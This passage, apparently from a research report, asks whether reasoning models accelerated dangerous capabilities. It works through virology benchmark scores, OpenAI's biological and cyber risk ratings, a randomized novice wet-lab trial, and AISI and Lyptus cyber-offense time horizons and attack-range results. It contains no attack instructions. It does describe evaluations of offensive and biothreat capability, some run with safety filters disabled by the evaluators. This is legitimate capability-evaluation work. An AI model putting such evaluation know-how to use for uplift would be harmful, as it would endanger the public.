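| October 2024 to April 2025 | 33.6% to 43.8% | 21 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| April 2025 to April 2026 | 43.8% to 52.0% | 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Scores rose slightly faster from the October Sonnet to o3 than between the two Sonnets in points per year, but no faster in doublings or logits. A line through the two Sonnets predicts 43.1% for o3's release date, so o3 was about two weeks ahead of that line. A line through the late-2022 score and the June Sonnet puts o3 about ten months ahead, but it also puts the October Sonnet about four months ahead. If progress in virology sped up at all in 2024, the speed-up seems to have started before reasoning models, as in the fits that place the ECI's breakpoint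 in April.

There are few data points, and each is uncertain. With 322 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models answered the same questions. The first row mixes scores on the text-only questions with scores on the full test. Both Sonnets come from Anthropic and may not have held the record when they were released. If Anthropic had already trained the October Sonnet with the kind of reinforcement learning that Kwa and colleagues suspect, some of its gain came from the new method.

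That last doubt doesn't apply in the same way to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training. Chow reports that a preview of it outscored GPT-4o by almost 10 percentage points, about the same as o3's lead over the October Sonnet. Ordinary improvements to a model that answers directly could therefore still raise virology scores substantially after reasoning models had arrived.

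### Prompted reasoning and extended thinking

Justen also compared two ways of getting a model to reason. Contrary to expectations, prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps before answering didn't substantially improve scores over asking for the answer directly. Extended thinking, the longer reasoning built into models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, typically did raise scores. The gain was about what would be expected from inference scaling, the usual pattern in which multiplying the compute spent on an answer by a given factor adds a similar gain each time.

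The contrast suggests that writing out steps helps little unless the model has been trained to use them. A model that lacks the relevant fact may not find it by writing more, just as a virologist who doesn't know why a culture failed won't find out by writing out the question. With training, a model can at least use longer thinking to check each statement against what it already knows.

The result supports the first premise of the view that reasoning models broke the trend, that reasoning training opened another way to turn compute into ability, in biology as well as in maths. It doesn't support the second premise, that scores rose above the older trend line, because the gain was the size predicted. The continued-scaling view fits the evidence up to April 2025 better, since scores were already climbing quickly and extended thinking added the expected amount. But Justen's comparison may understate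 the effect of reasoning training because it can't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed to models with thinking turned off.

Some benchmarks could hardly have shown a break. Scores levelled off well below 100% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, and on the biology parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Justen attributes the plateau to saturation and errors in the benchmarks.

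### Virology scores in 2026

In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. The newer one scored 52.0% on the full virology test, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, and outperformed every expert who took it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model that had beaten all the experts.

GPT-5.5 leads o3 by 8.2 points after almost a year, well under half the earlier pace. In the six-statement example, that gain would mean going from 87% to about 90% correct on single statements. Refusals don't explain the slowdown, since this version refused no questions.

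Scores on the test may be near their ceiling. In 2025, SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. If some answers in the key are wrong, the highest attainable score is below 100%. By July 2026, a revised version had 279 questions instead of 322. Results on SecureBio's other tests are also consistent with a ceiling. On World-Class Biology, which has 96 questions about very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, while the older GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 56% and 57% on the questions they agreed to answer. Excluding refusals may inflate the older models' scores, because the questions they refused could have been harder.

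Open-weight models have also outscored the experts. In November 2026, the developer Reflection compared its first model, Beam, with 12 others, running each model three times at its highest reasoning effort (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The virology comparison used only the 107 text questions from the revised test, on which experts average 21.1%. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, led with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 52%.

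The table shows these results alongside GPT-5.5's. The two virology rows use different questions, and the versions of the other tests may also differ, so a gap of a few points between columns means little.

| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Best open-weight model in Reflection's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, all 322 questions | 22.1% | 52.0% | |
| Virology, 107 revised text questions | 21.1% | | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
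| Molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Newer models didn't always do better. Kimi K3 scored 50.5% on the virology questions, the same as its predecessor Kimi K2.6, and GLM-5.3 scored below GLM-5.2. With 107 questions, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so these comparisons can't rule out modest progress, but they make it unlikely that virology scores were still climbing in 2026 at the late-2024 rate of 20 points a year.

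The slowdown resembles the fading of reasoning gains that the surge view predicts, but the fast period on this test began with models that answered directly, so there was no clear reasoning surge to fade. The milder version of that view predicts a return to the old pace, but the recent pace of 0.3 logits a year is less than half of the 0.7 before June 2024. A test close to its ceiling would produce the same slowdown whichever view is right. The virology scores do count against a simple extension of the ECI's break to biology, because a lasting change of slope in September 2024 should have led to faster progress in 2025 and 2026, and progress was slower.

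### OpenAI's biology classifications

A reader who saw only OpenAI's risk ratings would think the opposite, that reasoning models had greatly increased the danger. OpenAI went from a new Medium rating to precautionary High safeguards within about ten months of o1-preview.

| Date | Model | Position on biological risk | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Medium | Test results and expert assessments |
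| December 2024 | o1 | Medium | Test results and expert assessments |
| February 2025 | Deep research | "On the cusp" of High | Several biology evaluations and the expected trend |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High, still "on the cusp" | The same, with a forecast of crossing soon |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Precaution |

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) says chemical and biological risk had "recently" risen to Medium. The rating meant the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI thought the model couldn't enable non-experts to make one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill.

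Gains on biology tests supported the rating. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, o1 scored 59%, 18 points above GPT-4o. The average human expert scores 40% on this single-answer version of the questions and 22.1% on SecureBio's own test, which is marked more strictly. o1 and o1-preview also beat GPT-4o by 13 to 16 points on BioLP-Bench, which asks models to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and by 8 points on open-ended protocol questions. They still scored below the experts on both tests.

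As with autonomy, the choice of comparison model matters. OpenAI measured all of these gains against GPT-4o, not the October Sonnet. GPT-4o scored about 41% on the virology questions (59 minus 18), so it was already at the level of the average expert.

There is also little sign of continued acceleration within OpenAI's series. o1 did about as well as o1-preview on most of the biology tests and slightly worse on BioLP-Bench, where o1-preview scored 36% and o1 scored 33% to 34%. This looks more like a single jump in September 2024 than a lasting increase in the rate of progress, though three months is a short time to detect such an increase.

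On tasks that required action, reasoning models didn't show even a one-time jump. OpenAI gave models a computer and asked them to do a laboratory assistant's work, such as finding a genome sequence in a public database or ordering DNA. GPT-4 Turbo with a web browser, an older model, did best overall, and o1-preview came second. OpenAI concluded that models couldn't yet automate such work.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web research agent running on an early o3, reported that OpenAI's models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross the High threshold. Two months later, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* repeated that judgement and predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future", but rated neither model High. Every tested version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the median expert's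 42% on open-ended protocol questions, except a version of o3 that could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse. OpenAI warned that online discussion of the questions might have influenced answers.

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined deep research with tools for using a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the model as High capability in biology, which activated stronger safeguards, without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The decision reflects OpenAI's view of how serious a mistake would be, so it can't be counted as a measurement of a jump in ability.

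OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines the ratings, between o1 and o3, so the two ratings were made under different versions of the policy. Ratings based on thresholds also turn gradual gains into steps. The test scores are the relevant evidence on the trend. They rose clearly from GPT-4o to o1-preview but barely rose from o1-preview to o1, and o3 still trailed most of the expert baselines on protocols.

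### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a proven break in the trend of test scores would not show whether it mattered in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

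Participants worked alone for eight weeks between June and August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

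Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure.

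o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on the troubleshooting test when the trial began, and participants could use it. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Novices may not know which question to ask or recognise a wrong answer, whereas the virology test starts from a question that an expert has written well. They may also lack the skill to get the best out of the models. Four in ten AI users never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a flask and a paragraph can't.

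This trial is good evidence that test scores don't directly measure danger, but it doesn't show whether reasoning models broke the trend. It only compared people with AI to people without it, at one point in time. Measuring a trend requires at least two generations of models, and testing for a break requires a third group using the best models from before September 2024.

The AI group used both reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, and models that answered directly, such as GPT-4.5, and its members could switch freely between them. They got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The trial's design therefore makes it impossible to tell how much of any benefit came from each kind of model.

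The main outcome was also too rare for the trial to detect modest differences. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If 6.6% of one group succeeded, an 80% chance of detecting a true 1.4-fold effect would require roughly 1,500 people per group. Comparing an older model with a reasoning model would probably take even more people, since the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and none.

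The result also does not transfer to the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, because biology-specific tools have improved since the trial and novices are becoming more practised at using AI. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Repeating the same tasks with newer models would provide a second data point. It would be better to compare how far participants got through the procedures than how many completed them, since only nine did.

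## Cyber results

Besides autonomous software work, hacking is the dangerous skill where reasoning training is most likely to have broken the trend, because a program can grade the tasks. Cyber scores have risen very quickly since 2024. But most public data series start after o1-preview's release in September 2024 or leave that model out, so they show the recent pace much better than they show whether it changed then.

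### AISI's time horizon for hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023. Its "narrow" tasks ask a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, for example by taking apart a compiled program or attacking a website. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these tasks into four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest typically need more than ten years of experience.

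AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* converts the results into time horizons. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, under which Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time.

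In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result does not depend on any single model. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold a year at the November rate and 5.9-fold at the February rate.

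The size of that revision is puzzling. If both curves began with o1-preview, the November rate would give about 1.8 doublings in 14 months and the February rate about 3.6 in 17 months, so almost two doublings would have to fall in the three months between. Something like that may have happened. Peters (2025) notes in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that scores on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag test rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. But a few strong new models can also greatly steepen a trend line that covers a short period, and AISI fitted its older estimates to even fewer models than its newer ones.

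Neither estimate can show whether reasoning models broke the trend, because both fits start with the first reasoning models and have no earlier slope for comparison. AISI's data would look the same whether cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since 2022 or had doubled once a year until September 2024 and every 4.7 months afterwards.

### A series that goes back to 2019

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, built a series of cyber results that includes models from before reasoning models existed. It scored models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 on seven benchmarks, and ten security professionals helped set the human times for a new set of 291 tasks. According to the results quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models since 2019 and every 5.7 months among those released since 2024. The newest models, GPT-5.3-Codex and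 Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

At face value, this is a change in slope. Over two years, a 5.7-month doubling time gives 4.2 doublings and a 9.8-month one gives 2.4, so the faster trend ends up about 17 months ahead of the slower one.

Yet the list of models has an eleven-month gap. Its only 2024 models are Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, and the next is o3, from April 2025. It omits o1-preview and o1, along with both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest models of the time that answered directly. Lyptus's fit would look much the same if the pace had changed at any point during the gap or before it.

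The slower long-run rate also depends heavily on how the researchers scored models that can't hack at all. GPT-2 only continues text, so it can't run a command, read the output and try something else. The Lyptus study uses the five benchmarks from Peters's earlier *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), plus two that Peters planned to add. Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 worked examples to imitate on short command-line tasks, and scored them zero on every capture-the-flag challenge without running the models on them. He thought this was fair, and it probably is, but the oldest horizons therefore depend entirely on whether a model could complete a line of shell code.

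Peters's results also differ greatly from Lyptus's for the oldest models. He found a doubling time of about 5 months since 2019 and a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. On that trend, the horizon would have been roughly a thirtieth of a second in November 2019, the date he gives for GPT-2, although his shortest tasks take a person half a second. The Lyptus chart reproduced in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* shows GPT-2 at 30 seconds. That is about 900 times longer, or nearly ten doublings, even though the two studies are related and share five benchmarks.

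The next table shows how much this matters. Each row uses a line from an assumed horizon for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 3.2 hours in February 2026. The last column shows how far ahead of that line the frontier would be after two years at Lyptus's recent pace.

| GPT-2's horizon | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time since 2019 (months) | Lead after two years at the recent pace (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
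| 30 seconds | Lyptus | 9.8 | 17 |
| 2 seconds | METR's software tasks | 6.7 | 4 |
| 0.03 seconds | Implied by Peters's trend | 4.6 | −5 |

Lyptus's two doubling times support a break only if its score for GPT-2 is about right. Of the three rows, the top one comes from the most careful study, since Peters estimated most of his human times with an AI model's help and let each model try each task only once. But GPT-2's time horizon measures little that anyone would call hacking. The 5.7-month doubling time since 2024 doesn't depend on GPT-2, and AISI's 4.7 months is close to it despite different tasks and a different success rate. The evidence for the recent pace is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the pace has increased.

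### How the first reasoning models did

Lyptus and Peters both left out o1-preview and o1, as did AISI in its largest attack simulation. The two oldest models on that simulation's chart are GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AISI's time-horizon chart does include o1. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, o1 sits near the bottom left with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The oldest models on any rising curve would be there, so o1's position doesn't show whether it led the field when it came out.

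AISI's success rates by task difficulty are more useful because they start earlier. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models succeeded 9% of the time in late 2023 on apprentice tasks, which suit someone with one to three years in security. The rate was still just over 10% in early 2024 and had reached 50% by late 2025. Progress was slow before the spring of 2024 and fast at some point after it. This is equally consistent with a break when reasoning models arrived or a few months earlier.

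Success on the expert tasks came later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete one before April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3 and seven months after it released o1-preview. Every earlier reasoning model that AISI tested had therefore failed these tasks, as had the models that answered directly. The first success may have followed gradual improvement rather than a sudden gain.

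The later date fits METR's DeepSeek tests, which suggested that long chains of thought help little until a model is also good at taking actions. If that holds for hacking, the release of o3 is a better candidate for a break in the trend than that of o1-preview.

OpenAI's own capture-the-flag exercises can't settle whether reasoning models broke the trend, because the company rebuilt them. Epoch AI had to treat the results as two separate benchmarks, the original version for o3 and earlier models and the refactored one for GPT-5 and later. The original allows a comparison of o1 with o3 but not of o3 with later models.

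OpenAI also reports how often a model would solve an exercise at least once in 12 attempts. This is a useful measure of what a patient attacker could do, but because one success is enough, it can make an ordinary improvement look much larger.

Peters limited each attempt to 15 or 25 tool calls, whereas AISI limits tokens. A comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet could give different results under the two limits, and neither study includes one. Judging by these series, the first reasoning models may have led in cyber briefly or not at all.

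### Simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges usually test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion requires many in sequence. AISI built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish after gaining initial access. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and takes 7 steps. Neither range has active defenders, and models are not penalized for triggering alerts.

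*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the AISI study that introduced the ranges, compared seven models. With 10 million tokens, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The average gain was a little under half a step a month. Because the token budget was the same, larger budgets can't explain the improvement.

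However, later steps take longer, so a count of steps exaggerates progress early in the attack and understates it near the end. The study's best single run finished 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI's later posts put the human time for the full range at about 20 hours, which would change the horizon of any model that completed it.

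Raising the token budget from 10 to 100 million improved the models' results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get that gain. Lyptus also found that time horizons grew with larger budgets. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, which is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace Lyptus measured.

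AISI's trend understates the growth in what a well-funded attacker could do, because it is measured with a 2.5-million-token cap and AISI finds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. AISI kept the cap so that old and new models would be comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The slope at 100 million tokens would probably be steeper, and a larger share of it would come from spending. This fits Ord's prediction that further gains would come mostly from more compute per answer.

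According to AISI, a 100-million-token run at the developers' advertised prices costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far in the company attack as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. On the narrow tasks, it matched models released four months before it. Open-weight models had trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so they seem to have gained on it in cyber, unlike in METR's autonomy series.

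### The jump of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. AISI counts both among "some of the largest jumps" in cyber ability since it began testing. That period includes the release of o1-preview, so AISI's record does not show the changes of late 2024 as exceptional.

Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the cap. Both models were well above the trend of doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, or 23 months, but Mythos Preview arrived about six months after Sonnet 4.5. Other models account for some of that gain, because AISI ranks Sonnet 4.5 below the best cyber models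 of its time.

Six tasks are very little evidence, though. A model that could solve 80% of all eight-hour tasks would have a 26% chance of solving six out of six, and one that could solve 60% would have a 5% chance. The tasks also can't establish an upper limit, since none in the set takes longer than 12 hours. AISI therefore gives very wide error bars and leaves open whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

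The ranges add evidence that doesn't depend on human time estimates. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested was the first model to complete the company attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. With 100 million tokens each, it averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. At the earlier rate of about half a step a month, a six-step gain would have taken more than a year, but the models are only two months apart. The comparison is rough because the earlier rate comes from runs with a smaller budget.

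A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in training) then completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. Cooling Tower is the more interesting result because no model had finished it before.

Epoch AI measured the same leap on its cyber index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). People argued publicly about whether the leap was real, partly because they confused two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the one that Anthropic gave to its partners was much better at writing exploits. Several of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference.

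A seven-month lead is about the same as o1-preview's on the general index, which was six months when measured from the fitted line for other models. The two jumps therefore seem similar in size, though the intervals are wide. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead of other reasoning models, so the arrival of reasoning can't explain their lead. Anyone who thinks the 2024 change alone set the pace of dangerous capabilities has to explain a second change in cyber 19 months later.

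The lead is also mostly in exploiting weaknesses, which an attacker has to find first. For discovery, Epoch AI looked at published vulnerabilities, one of the real-world measures that Lewis recommends. Reports of High and Critical flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million in credits into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with heavier spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview reported one minor vulnerability and four false ones. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

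The April 2026 jump might look more like ordinary progress at equal cost than it does at equal tokens. The security company XBOW called Mythos Preview a major advance and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. But according to The Decoder, XBOW also judged that an agent built on GPT-5.5 often does as well or better for less money when given more time.

Results from later models will distinguish a one-time jump in cyber capabilities from a lasting increase in their growth rate, but the first results, from Mythos 5, are ambiguous. Anthropic released the model in June and described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. On one benchmark of complete attacks, it finished 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. These results fit both a single jump followed by normal growth and two months of faster growth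 on benchmarks where scores are already near the maximum.

### OpenAI's cyber ratings

OpenAI's ratings provide dates but not measurements. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, dated 5 February 2026, as a precaution treats the model as the company's first at the High level for cyber. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, the next level up. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published that month, covers this step.

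The High rating came 17 months after o1-preview, so OpenAI's cyber ratings don't mark the arrival of reasoning models the way its Medium rating for biology did. The Critical rating followed only about seven months after High. Over that period, the time horizon would have grown less than threefold on AISI's pre-Mythos trend, and by more if the trend steepened after April. The ratings are consistent with either trend.

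The date when models cross a threshold also depends on the evaluator's token budget. The horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High, more than tripled in Lyptus's tests when the researchers gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. A developer that tests with small budgets will see its models reach a threshold months later than one that uses as many tokens as a determined attacker would.
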